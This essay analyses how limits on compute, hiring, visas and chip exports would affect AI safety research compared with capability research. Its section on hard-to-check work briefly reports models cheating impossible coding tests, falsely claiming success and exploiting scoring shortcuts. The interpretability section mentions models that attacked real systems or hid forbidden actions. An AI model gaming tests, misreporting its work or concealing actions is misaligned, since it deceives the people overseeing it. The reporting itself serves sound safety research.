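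Whether agents still need human ideas seems to depend on the task. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no difference. Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a different starting direction led to faster progress and a better final result, because agents left to themselves soon converged on a few approaches. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in generating ideas. In the first two projects, people had already decided what counted as success, whereas creating a benchmark involves making that decision.

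### Why hard-to-check work may gain less

Capability researchers usually have a clear score to improve. They train a model, run it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. If a change is a mistake, a later test will probably reveal it, and they can try again. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much alignment research lacks this kind of feedback. Before releasing a model, researchers need to know whether it will behave badly once it is in use.

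This leaves many tasks where experts can't agree on what a good answer looks like, or tend to agree on a wrong one. Agents trained on human approval will learn to produce work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents can also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might tip off a model that it is being tested for scheming by naming a file "scheming_test.py". On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. The researchers caught both problems because they knew the tasks were impossible.

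Combining results is another weak point. If ten tests would each miss a dangerous model half the time, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand when the tests are independent, but still one in two when they share the same blind spot. Many copies of one model are likely to share blind spots in their research. Bowkis and colleagues fear that a safety assessment based on such research could be wrong despite seemingly overwhelming evidence, even if no agent sabotages the work.

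A made-up example shows how this could affect the balance between the two fields. Suppose agents do easily scored work ten times as fast as people and can't help with the rest. If 90% of capability research is easy to score but only 60% of safety research is, capability research speeds up 5.3-fold and safety research 2.2-fold. Taking the agents away would then slow capability research by a factor more than twice as large as for safety research, which is an argument for limits on AI research labour.

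Wen and colleagues are more optimistic. They describe alignment research as short of people rather than ideas, so each well-defined problem that agents take over frees someone to work on vaguer ones. They expect the main bottleneck to become designing good tests, since a reliable test makes a vague problem well-defined. If agents found a general way for weak supervisors to train stronger models, developers could use it to train agents on tasks that people can't score.

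That reply is partly convincing, because the ten faults in Chen and colleagues' study are real safety problems and all of them had usable tests. Some capability research is also hard to score. Choosing what to work on takes judgement in both fields, and people still do most of that at the leading laboratories. But good tests are hard to write. Wen and colleagues tried to make theirs resistant to cheating, but the agents still found that the most common answer to the mathematics problems was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak supervisor. *Aligning Autoresearch* also reports that current agents are poor at finding such cheats. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some faults may appear only when agents work for days, and each test could then take many long runs.

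### The share of laboratory resources that goes to safety

In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute for safety research. The share was about 12 percent for the compute used in research that AI itself carried out. The company calls these estimates conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capability, and the compute that runs its safety classifiers. It also says the share understates its overall safety effort because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training.

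| Source | Figure | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 6% of AI research compute for safety | Company's own measurement |
| Anthropic, same week | 12% of compute for AI-run research for safety | Company's own measurement |
| Gan | 5% of all compute for safety, 50% for capability research | Assumption in a model |
| Dean and Larsen | Capability research at 66% of compute without pacing, 20% with it | Example of a disclosure |
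| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% of the compute secured by then | Promise |

Dean and Larsen (2026) invented the figures in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* to show what a company's public report might look like. Gan's 5 percent and Anthropic's 6 percent are shares of different totals, because only Gan's total includes the compute that serves customers. Anthropic's share would be lower if its total included that compute.

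Six percent of a large laboratory's research compute still costs a lot of money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). If half of that went to research and development, safety's six percent was about $300 million in three months. At that rate, Wen and colleagues' whole experiment cost as much as eight minutes of Anthropic's safety research. Either the company runs a huge number of small projects or, more likely, it spends much of its safety compute on large-model research whose cost it doesn't publish. The cheap published projects may therefore make safety research look less dependent on compute than it is.

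Anthropic's two percentages also suggest that safety researchers use about twice as large a share of their compute to run agents as other researchers do, since safety has 6 percent of all research compute but 12 percent of the compute for AI-run research. This is weak evidence because it covers a single week at one company, but it is consistent with safety research relying more on labour than on large experiments.

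Information about staff is harder to find. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses publications as a stand-in and finds a clear downward trend in safety's share of Anthropic's papers, though it notes that the number of safety papers may have held steady while the product teams published more. A count of papers also leaves out any research a company doesn't publish.

OpenAI reportedly broke its 2023 pledge, but even if kept, the pledge would have covered a shrinking share of the company's compute, because the amount was tied to what OpenAI had in 2023. You estimates that the company's spending on compute triples each year. At that rate, reserving a fifth of the 2023 level for all four years of the pledge would have taken less than 1 percent of its compute spending by 2026. A pledge based on current compute would have avoided this decline, and proposals for required minimum shares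 take that form.

### What a cut in compute would hurt

A cap on the size of training runs would not affect most of this work directly. None of the published projects trained a frontier model from scratch, and the two that worked on Claude models started from ones Anthropic had already built. The cap would affect safety research mainly by delaying the next generation of models, which researchers need both to study and to use as assistants. A general cut in compute would affect more of the work, because it would also limit inference.

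| Kind of safety work | Likely effect of a fourfold cut in all compute |
|---|---|
| Theory | Slight, through slower or dearer AI assistants |
| Interpretability | Slight for small models, serious for mapping frontier models |
| Training methods | Slight when people test short fixes, serious when agents do the research or each test takes days |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Slight, since fewer new models would need testing |
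| Weak-to-strong supervision | Slight for small models, serious for trials at production scale |
| Monitoring | Slight, since it shrinks along with the use of AI |

These are judgements from a handful of projects, not measurements. Gan's model makes the more favourable assumption that the growth of safety knowledge depends on safety's share of a laboratory's compute rather than the amount it receives. If that were true, a cut in compute that left the shares unchanged would not slow safety research. This may be close to true for theory and small experiments, but it can't be right for research done by AI agents, because a laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer agents.

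Safety research uses so little of a laboratory's research compute that the laboratory could protect it from cuts while taking little from other research. If Anthropic lost three quarters of its research compute, it could give safety research the same amount as before by raising its share from 6 to 24 percent. Researchers outside the laboratories could probably continue small projects too. If a chip shortage made inference four times as expensive, one of Chen and colleagues' agents would cost about $16 an hour, roughly a ninth of what they paid a person.

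Longer experiments would be harder to protect from a compute limit. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for several days, trying to fix it could take many runs of that length instead of half an hour on one chip. Researchers will need more of these experiments as models become more capable, so a limit that does little harm to safety research today could do much more harm in a few years.

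## Researchers, serial time and limits on hiring

Some safety research may be hard to speed up with more chips or more people, because each step depends on the result of the one before. If so, safety researchers need time more than they need colleagues, and a restriction helps them mainly by delaying dangerous AI. Limits on hiring might also do little harm to this research, since if adding people doesn't speed it up, it may progress about as fast with somewhat fewer.

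### The case that safety needs time more than people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this argument in 2013 while considering whether faster economic growth is good for the world. He expected the future to depend on a race between safe and unsafe AI. Safe AI seemed to him to need mathematical insights that build on one another, whereas a developer who ignored safety could combine many people's separate contributions and rely more on brute computing power. Faster growth would therefore speed up unsafe AI more than safe AI. He preferred a world where unsafe AI would arrive by default in 2055 to one where it would arrive in 2035.

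One critic thought the argument depended on so many separate claims that the chance of all of them being true was below one percent. Yudkowsky replied that almost any event looks improbable if someone breaks it into enough supposed requirements and leaves out the other ways it could happen. His reply is fair, but the claims still need checking.

Another critic doubted the claim about capability, arguing that progress in chips is more serial than safety research because the chip industry already has all the money it can use. Events since then mostly support Yudkowsky. Training compute has grown much faster than computing speed per dollar, mostly because companies bought more chips and ran them for longer, which takes money rather than a sequence of insights. It is much harder to check whether safety research is more serial.

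### Soares's example

Nate Soares (2022), also of MIRI, illustrates the claim with made-up numbers in *a note about differential technological development*. He supposes that aligning a powerful AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of them as separate five-year projects. The other 100 consist of four projects that can run at the same time but take 25 years each, however many people help.

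The table assumes that four people start on the long projects at once and everyone else works on the short ones.

| Researchers | Years to finish the short projects | Years to finish everything |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 15 | 25 |
| 184 | 5 | 25 |

Doubling the staff from 20 to 40 saves 25 years, but doubling it again to 80 saves no more time. A hiring limit would therefore delay the work by 25 years if it cut the staff from 40 to 20, but would cause no delay if it cut the staff from 80 to 40.

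The field may need to be much larger than 40 before extra people stop helping. Soares suggests that, more realistically, only a tenth of researchers would do the job correctly, and only half the time, so finishing the short projects in 25 years would take about 720 people. The long projects can also be understaffed. A commenter on the post points out that the argument assumes someone assigns researchers to the right problems. If only two people work on the long projects, and they start the second pair of projects after finishing the first, the research takes 50 years instead of the 25 it would take with four people.

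Suppose the field has enough people and powerful AI is 26 years away, so the long projects would finish with a year to spare. If someone brings the date forward by two years, those projects finish a year too late, even if all 900 person-years of short projects get done in exchange. This is why Soares rejects the common defence that a project is worthwhile if it advances alignment more than capability. In his view, such projects mostly produce alignment work that could have been divided among many people, and they reduce the serial time left. He makes a partial exception for theoretical research that tackles the serial part, provided researchers avoid publishing results that could bring powerful AI much closer.

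Some researchers expect alignment to become easier once a dangerous system exists to study, because the field will attract more talent and money. Soares replies that this would add many researcher-years but few calendar years, because several groups would probably reach the same point at about the same time and security is too poor to protect a lead. He also thinks fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts until a new generation replaces them. If alignment needs three such replacements, five years will be too short, however many researchers the field has.

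Commenters asked whether capability research has long serial projects too. If it does, doing the rest of the work in parallel would not bring powerful AI any closer, and the trade that Soares rejects would have no downside. METR's tentative finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is evidence against this, because it suggests that extra labour still speeds up capability research.

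No data supports the figure of 25 years, yet the size of the restrictions needed depends heavily on it. In the earlier illustration, where dangerous capability is three years away, delaying it for 25 years would require a general compute cut of about 110-fold, even if compute would otherwise stay constant. If Soares's numbers are roughly right, modest restrictions are nearly useless, and only something like MIRI's proposed halt, which might last decades, would be enough. If safety needs only a year or two of serial work, much smaller restrictions can help.

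### Does growth make research less parallel?

An early reply to Yudkowsky accepted that safety research is more serial but argued that economic growth should help it. If each person gets more done and the number of researchers stays about the same, one person can do work that several would otherwise have shared. This in effect gives each researcher a longer career before a successor has to start from scratch. On this view, growth is more like slowing down time, because driverless cars and other conveniences give people more time to think.

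The reply works only if growth also speeds up the thinking. Suppose better tools double what people achieve in a year, including their deepest work. The 25-year safety projects then take 12.5 years and the 26-year deadline becomes 13, so the projects still finish just in time. If the tools speed up everything except insight, the deadline falls to 13 years but the long projects still take 25.

The number of AI researchers has also grown, with laboratories at least doubling their staff each year. So growth has so far mostly added people and chips working in parallel, the kind of growth Yudkowsky worried about.

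### Christiano's view of people and time

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, saw more value in adding people. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, Christiano said that speeding up all AI research equally would be roughly neutral for alignment. He would also welcome a world with twice as many people in machine learning if half of them cared about the long term, even though it would leave less time to work on alignment. In Soares's example, this trade could be fatal, because adding sympathetic colleagues, however many, cannot make up for a lost year.

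Christiano listed several kinds of alignment research that could use more people, including theory, experiments on how well people can judge AI systems' answers, and building and testing alignment methods in real models. He thought money was hard to spend on theory but was keen to add people to all three. The experiments and engineering look much easier to divide among researchers than a 25-year theoretical project.

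This stems from a disagreement about what safety requires. Christiano once thought an AI system would need to understand exactly what people want over the very long term. By 2019 he thought it might only need to respect people's short-term wishes well enough for them to stay in control and correct its course. He also thought developers might succeed without a full theory by testing systems in many unusual situations. If these approaches are enough, there is less deep theory to do, and probably less serial work.

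In the comments on Soares's post, a defender of his view replies that researchers' problem is not knowing how to align a powerful system even in principle, and that nobody is asking for a proof of safety. The defender expects that once researchers have a workable framework, a huge number of engineers could help build on it. The two sides therefore mainly disagree about whether today's methods already provide that framework.

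Recent experiments with AI agents give each side some support. Chen and colleagues' agents worked in parallel and made progress on every fault, so people or agents can divide up at least some real alignment work. But nearly all the agents' methods against sycophancy refined one known approach, and Soares would say that there was never a shortage of labour for this kind of work.

### Can AI compress serial time?

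AI systems that do research quickly might shorten even the serial work. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, discussed this hope in a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He wanted to use AI to automate alignment research, but OpenAI disbanded his team in 2024, before it had fully tested the plan.

Experiments limit how far faster thinking can help. Each of Chen and colleagues' agents made about 32 half-hour training runs. If an agent ran them one at a time and used all 48 hours, training took about 16 of those hours, so faster thinking could have let it finish at most about three times as fast. Theorists don't have to wait for training runs, but people still need time to check and understand an AI system's theoretical work.

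Using AI to speed up research would also bring the deadline closer. To fit 25 years of serial safety research into three, AI would have to speed it up more than eightfold while barely speeding up capability research. If AI speeds up both equally, safety gains nothing relative to capability. Capability research may gain more, because much alignment research is hard to score.

One commenter on Soares's post hopes that each generation of aligned AI can help align the next. But they say this works only if alignment methods stay ahead of capability, which would probably require developers to agree not to build systems they can't yet align. This version of the reply is therefore not an alternative to restricting AI development.

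### Interpretability under a short deadline

If researchers expect to have little time, they have a reason to drop long projects, even ones that safety may eventually need. Anthropic's interpretability team may be an example. It used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into meaningful parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science.

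One reason Lindsey gives for the team's change of course is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs may miss more problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey doesn't name a deadline as the cause, and the team might have changed course even with plenty of time, because explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult. Still, a project that takes decades can't compete for staff with work that has to produce results in 18 months.

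Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change earlier, moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and measures its progress with experiments (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

Work by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, shows what the field could lose if everyone did this. Early researchers had found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and began training second models to separate the concepts in the first. After many months of re-examining the evidence, Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread it, because flaws in the old network's design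 and weak research tools made the neurons seem to mix concepts more than they did. In one image model, ordinary design improvements raised the share of last-layer neurons that are easy to interpret from almost zero to between 99 and 100 percent.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, much of the field spent years building on a mistaken concept, and slow re-examination corrected it rather than a larger team. This matches the pattern Soares describes. It also fits his defenders' view of what happens next, because Cammarata proposes using many AI agents to test explanations of the network's own neurons. Researchers with an 18-month horizon may have less reason to spend many months questioning results that everyone accepts.

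### Visas, security rules and non-compete terms

AI safety and AI capability research employ people with similar skills, so a limit on hiring or migration will usually affect both. Researchers who are denied visas can often continue their work in another country. If the United States turns away a capability researcher, a foreign laboratory may hire that person, so capability progress slows less worldwide than in the United States. A safety theorist can also work almost anywhere, but a safety researcher who needs access to the internals of an American company's model may have no good alternative abroad.

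Exemptions from visa limits can favour one field over another. The United States caps the number of new H-1B visas, its main visa for skilled workers, but exempts universities and nonprofit research organisations. This should help independent safety groups that qualify, but not safety teams inside companies, which have the best access to frontier models.

Security rules can bar foreign staff from seeing a model's weights, code or training methods. A company would then lose some of its capability and safety researchers. The safety researchers could still do theory or study small open models, but frontier capability research almost by definition needs the restricted material. The rules could therefore slow capability research more than safety research, unless they also shut out foreign testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Better security would also make models harder for rivals to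 steal, which could give a cautious leading developer more time.

A non-compete clause stops an employee from joining a rival for a set period. This slows the spread of training methods, mainly to companies behind the frontier. It also stops safety researchers from taking useful methods to companies that need them. If one of these researchers leads a serial project, a year away from it may delay the project by a year, because a replacement would have to learn the subject first. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most non-compete clauses, so they probably restrain few of those companies' staff.

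The two fields share training as well as skills. In the 2019 interview, Wiblin suggested that people with machine learning skills who couldn't yet get a safety job should work on AI in general and move to alignment later. Christiano basically agreed. Wiblin worried that some people would stay in general AI work and persuade themselves that it was useful enough. A strict limit on capability hiring would close this route into safety, but it would also prevent people from staying in capability work when they had planned to move.

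### What the headcounts show

Recent counts of researchers are too incomplete to show whether a limit on researchers would affect safety or capabilities more. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work in that branch of interpretability. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the top AI companies had around 5,000 technical staff.

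These figures don't give a meaningful ratio, because the first covers a single branch of safety research and the second includes the companies' own safety staff. Laboratories are also growing so fast that a count can be badly out of date within a year. Perhaps only hundreds of the 5,000 are critical to frontier development. A narrow rule aimed at them could therefore slow capability progress more than a general limit that mostly kept out junior staff, and it would be easier to write the narrow rule to exempt safety researchers.

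To predict how a visa rule would affect AI safety and capability research, a government would need to know what share of researchers in each field depends on visas and how many of them could continue their work abroad. It would also help to know how many safety and capability researchers came through the same university and training programmes. Separating the figures by field is necessary but difficult, since the same person may do both kinds of work. Without these figures, there is little basis for claiming that a general migration limit favours either safety or capability.

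### Whether the smaller field loses more

In the earlier formula, an equal percentage cut in labour does more harm to the field with the higher labour exponent, regardless of headcount. But size matters when people move between the fields, because a move that barely affects the larger field can greatly change the smaller one.

Suppose a company has 1,000 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers. The table uses the labour exponents from the earlier illustration (0.55 for capability and 0.8 for safety) and is calculated as if the company employed every researcher in both fields.

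| Change | Capability staff | Safety staff | Years to dangerous capability | Years to adequate safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| A limit removes a tenth of each group | 900 | 90 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Same limit, then 50 safety staff move to capability | 950 | 40 | 3.1 | 10.4 |
| No limit, 100 capability staff move to safety | 900 | 200 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The hiring limit itself has little effect on either field. The serious harm comes if the company then fills half the gaps in its capability teams by moving people from its safety teams. A ban on outside hiring that ignored internal transfers would encourage these moves.

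Moving researchers from capability work to safety looks surprisingly effective. A tenth of the capability staff is enough to double the safety staff, and adequate safety then arrives before the danger. This assumes that capability researchers are just as good at safety research from their first day, which is generous, and that none of the work is serial. If two of the five years of safety work are serial, doubling the staff still leaves adequate safety 3.7 years away, about six months after the danger. The transfer puts safety first only if less than about nine months of the work is serial.

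A small field can also depend heavily on a few people. Suppose a different person leads each of Soares's four long projects, and a new visa rule gives each leader a one-in-ten chance of losing the right to work. The field needs all four projects, and there is a 34 percent chance that at least one loses its leader. Capability research depends less on individuals where several companies are working on the same idea.

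AI agents reduce the effect of hiring limits in both fields, but probably not equally. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, losing half the researchers would cut total workdays by only 12 percent if the agents kept working as before. That figure understates the loss, because people still choose most of the research directions. The gap is largest for research whose results only people can judge, which seems to be more common in safety than in capability work.

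## Chip export controls

An export control slows only developers in the countries it targets, so it mainly changes the gap between rivals, whereas a cap on everyone's compute slows the whole field. The first dangerous model will probably come from whoever is ahead, so restricting the developers behind doesn't directly delay it, but it does change how long the leader could wait without being overtaken.

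In the earlier illustration, dangerous capability is three years away and adequate safety is five years away. Suppose this timeline applies to the leader, a rival in another country is six months behind, and neither copies the other.

| Restriction | Years until leader reaches dangerous capability | Same, for the rival | Years to adequate safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Fourfold cut in everyone's compute | 5.6 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
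| Fourfold cut in the rival's compute only | 3.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Without export controls, a leader that stops just short of dangerous capability has six months before the rival reaches it, but needs to wait two years for safety. If the controls cut the rival's compute by three quarters, the leader can wait the full two years with 18 months to spare. A 2.2-fold cut would be just enough. But the leader doesn't have to wait, and if it carries on as before, dangerous capability arrives two years before safety, as it would without the controls.

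### What the US rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. It loosened one restriction in January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, the agency now reviews some applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. Under the rule published in the Federal Register, buyers must screen remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment.

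Chips outside China have been harder to control. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped a broader set of rules, which left it unclear whether the licence requirement still applied. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, as CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains. By then, hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad, according to one industry source cited in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*.

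Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting chips in other companies' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop this (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than the computing power of about 760 H100s. Data centres already above that level have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for US-based companies.

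The threshold hinders frontier training much more than small safety projects. At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about five months to train a model like DeepSeek-R1. The same number of chips could repeat all 1,601 of Chen and colleagues' alignment experiments in about an hour. However, a data centre's Chinese customers all seem to share one allowance.

### A large compute gap and a small capability gap

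In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* put the US share of AI compute at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a ratio of about six to one. Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. The estimates may use different methods, so the difference doesn't prove that the gap has grown. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

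American AI models are only months ahead of Chinese ones. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the lead at four to eight months. In April, Epoch AI found that the gap had stayed roughly constant, and tentatively attributed this to a compute gap that had also changed little. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Years of controls have therefore not produced a steadily growing lead. They may still have worked, since nobody knows how close Chinese models would be without them.

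One explanation is that scarcity makes developers more efficient, because companies with few chips have more reason to try risky methods that save compute. DeepSeek-R1 used perhaps a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's competing model, o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. Z.ai claims that its new GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models about three to four times its size. But Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute find better methods faster overall. Experiments need chips, some methods help most at large scale, and richer companies can also copy published ideas.

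Distillation, or training on the outputs of US models, probably helps more. Epoch AI estimates that it can cut the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, and by much more on some narrow ones. A several-fold cut narrows a tenfold compute gap but doesn't close it. Distillation also needs little data. Developers can distil R1's abilities with about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But distilled models often do worse outside the tasks they trained on, and US companies can keep their best models private.

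Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. In July 2026 it nearly matched the leading US systems despite the company's limited compute. However, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports allegations that Moonshot improperly copied US models and used export-controlled Nvidia chips, so K3 is weak evidence that efficiency alone can make up for scarcity. Moonshot also had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the compute to serve them, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026).

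The November rule could have a larger effect. If Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but better safeguards against distillation have already delayed it, and the chip rule could push it into 2027.

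Moonshot's figure is a forecast, and the rule is only weeks old. With a compute exponent of 0.45, a developer that loses about 79 percent of its research compute progresses at half its previous pace. Moonshot hasn't said how much of its compute is abroad, so its estimate can't be used to test the exponent. Release dates are also only a rough guide to pace, because a company can wait longer and release a bigger improvement. If Moonshot's pace did halve while the leaders kept theirs, a six-month gap would grow to 18 months in two years.

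### A slower leader also slows its followers

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable models to distil and fewer new methods to copy or steal. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US development stopped. If China is four to eight months behind, that implies it would progress at between a third and two thirds of the pace it now needs to keep up with the United States.

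If a leader that is six months ahead halves its pace, a rival that invents everything itself catches up in a year. If half of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, and that half also slows by half, catching up takes two years. This probably overstates the delay at first, because the rival can keep learning from models that already exist.

If the leader blocks copying completely, the same rival slows to half its old pace, and the leader can halve its own pace without losing any of its lead. Safeguards against distillation can therefore give the leader time for caution, as chip controls can, but theft could cancel the effect of both. Parrack calls the US lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or algorithmic secrets, and notes that US laboratories are not on track to keep out a determined state. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing capability research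 while rapidly improving security might even leave the United States further ahead by the time AI is superhuman.

### Safety research in China

There is much less evidence about how controls affect safety. Moonshot deliberately limited an upgraded Kimi model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). So at least one Chinese developer reports putting some effort into safety while short of chips. But the article is a state-run newspaper's account of a product launch, and it doesn't show how much testing the company did or how well the limits work.

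There seems to be no Chinese figure comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute for safety. Without such figures from before and after a new control, nobody can tell whether scarcity reduces the share. Many alignment experiments need little compute, which suggests that Chinese researchers could continue a lot of small projects. Safety work on frontier models would be harder to protect. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. A company with that much less compute than Anthropic would have to devote 21 percent of its research compute to safety to match Anthropic's amount. A company that is turning away customers or running late with a model has strong reasons not to do that, and may be tempted to shorten its testing too.

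The loss to safety research worldwide is probably smaller. Suppose researchers in the restricted country produce a tenth of the world's safety progress. With the compute exponent of 0.2 assumed earlier, cutting their compute to a quarter means adequate safety takes 5.1 years instead of 5. If they produce three tenths, the delay is about five months. The more serious risk is that the restricted country's own models are less safe because its developers lack the chips or time to apply methods that others have found.

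Controls might also make cooperation harder. Yu writes that the dispute over Kimi K3 has put US–Chinese cooperation on AI at risk. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2*, writes that Chinese officials and state-backed media see the US allegations as part of a campaign to contain China's AI industry. Anthropic, by contrast, presents two scenarios for 2028 and thinks engaging with China on safety is more likely to succeed in the one where the United States has tightened its controls and kept its compute lead.

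Neither supporters nor critics of chip controls have shown how the controls affect cooperation between the US and China on AI safety. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said he understood that Chinese officials had shown little interest when US delegations raised AI safety. Strict chip controls were already in place by then, so the controls may have caused the lack of interest, or it may have predated them. Amodei also hoped that DeepSeek would copy Anthropic's published safety methods, which would not require an agreement between governments.

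### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Amodei has made the best-known argument that export controls help safety. In the ChinaTalk interview, he worried that if the US and China were evenly matched, neither would dare to slow down. Controls could widen the US lead without US companies having to speed up. With a two-year lead, those companies might spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead.

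Parrack assumes that slowing down would improve safety and argues that the United States could probably do so without falling behind China, because its main advantage is in compute, where it leads by several years, compared with a few months in research. A 3.5-fold compute advantage might make research about 1.9 times as fast, so a US laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with under a third of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If China put half its compute into research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China to run AI in its economy and armed forces.

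The 1.9-fold estimate implies a compute exponent of about one half. With an exponent of 0.2, the lowest published figure for capability research, the same compute advantage would make research only 1.3 times as fast. A US laboratory could still match its rival with the same fraction of its own compute, but its smaller lead in speed would be easier to lose if the rival had better researchers or copied its methods.

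Parrack also considers three objections, one of which is that China might pool its compute in one project while US companies compete with one another. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that the compute available to a country's best laboratory matters more than the national total. It says China has enough chips to match training clusters of about 100,000 chips, and possibly larger ones. But China's 12 percent share of AI compute in 2025 was about the same as OpenAI's alone, so pooling all of it would give one Chinese project roughly as much compute as OpenAI and leave none for other Chinese users.

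The second objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is developing AI slowly. This is more worrying than the first, because the United States would then have neither speed nor a compute advantage over its rival. The loophole for foreign subsidiaries stayed open for about a year, which is longer than the US lead in capability. A government that relies on controls to give it time to be cautious would need to know how many chips are getting past them.

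The United States might also lose its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project proposes that it speed up again if China is about to take the lead, but that requires time and good information about unreleased Chinese models. If a new training run takes three months, as Epoch AI supposes, a developer with a four-month lead has only a month to notice the problem and react.

### When one developer's advantage reduces the risk

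The earlier model from Jensen and colleagues can also show what happens when compute becomes more expensive for one of two competing developers, as it does under an export control. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of their combined performance, and in the basic version either developer can cause a disaster.

The table applies their equations to two developers that start out identical. Safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute. The trade-off exponent is 1.5, so one percent more performance reduces safety by 1.5 percent. Each developer's loss from a disaster equals the value of winning.

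| Change in the price of compute | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9% |
| Halved for one developer | 11.1% |
| Cut to a tenth for one developer | 10.6% |
| Doubled for one developer | 10.3% |
| Doubled for both | 10.1% |
| Ten times higher for one developer | 8.3% |
| Ten times higher for both | 8.4% |

As before, a small discount for one developer increases the risk, but a very large one reduces it. Raising the rival's price reduces the risk whether the price doubles or rises tenfold. With a tenfold increase, restricting one developer works about as well as restricting both, because the unrestricted developer faces less competition and can aim for lower performance.

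When the price of compute doubles for the restricted developer, it puts 64 percent of its compute into performance instead of 60 percent, leaving a smaller share for safety. Risk still falls because the developer has less compute in total and builds a weaker system. But risk can rise if performance does less harm to safety. With a trade-off exponent of 0.5, doubling one developer's price raises the chance of a disaster from 27 to 28 percent, because the developer can afford less safety work and its weaker system doesn't reduce risk enough to make up for the loss.

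Jensen and colleagues' model considers the case where only the winner can cause a disaster. They find that it is better for governments to help the developer who thinks safety is harder than to help its competitor, provided the two developers' beliefs differ enough. If the difference is small, helping the cautious developer can do more harm, because its less cautious rival reacts by taking bigger risks.

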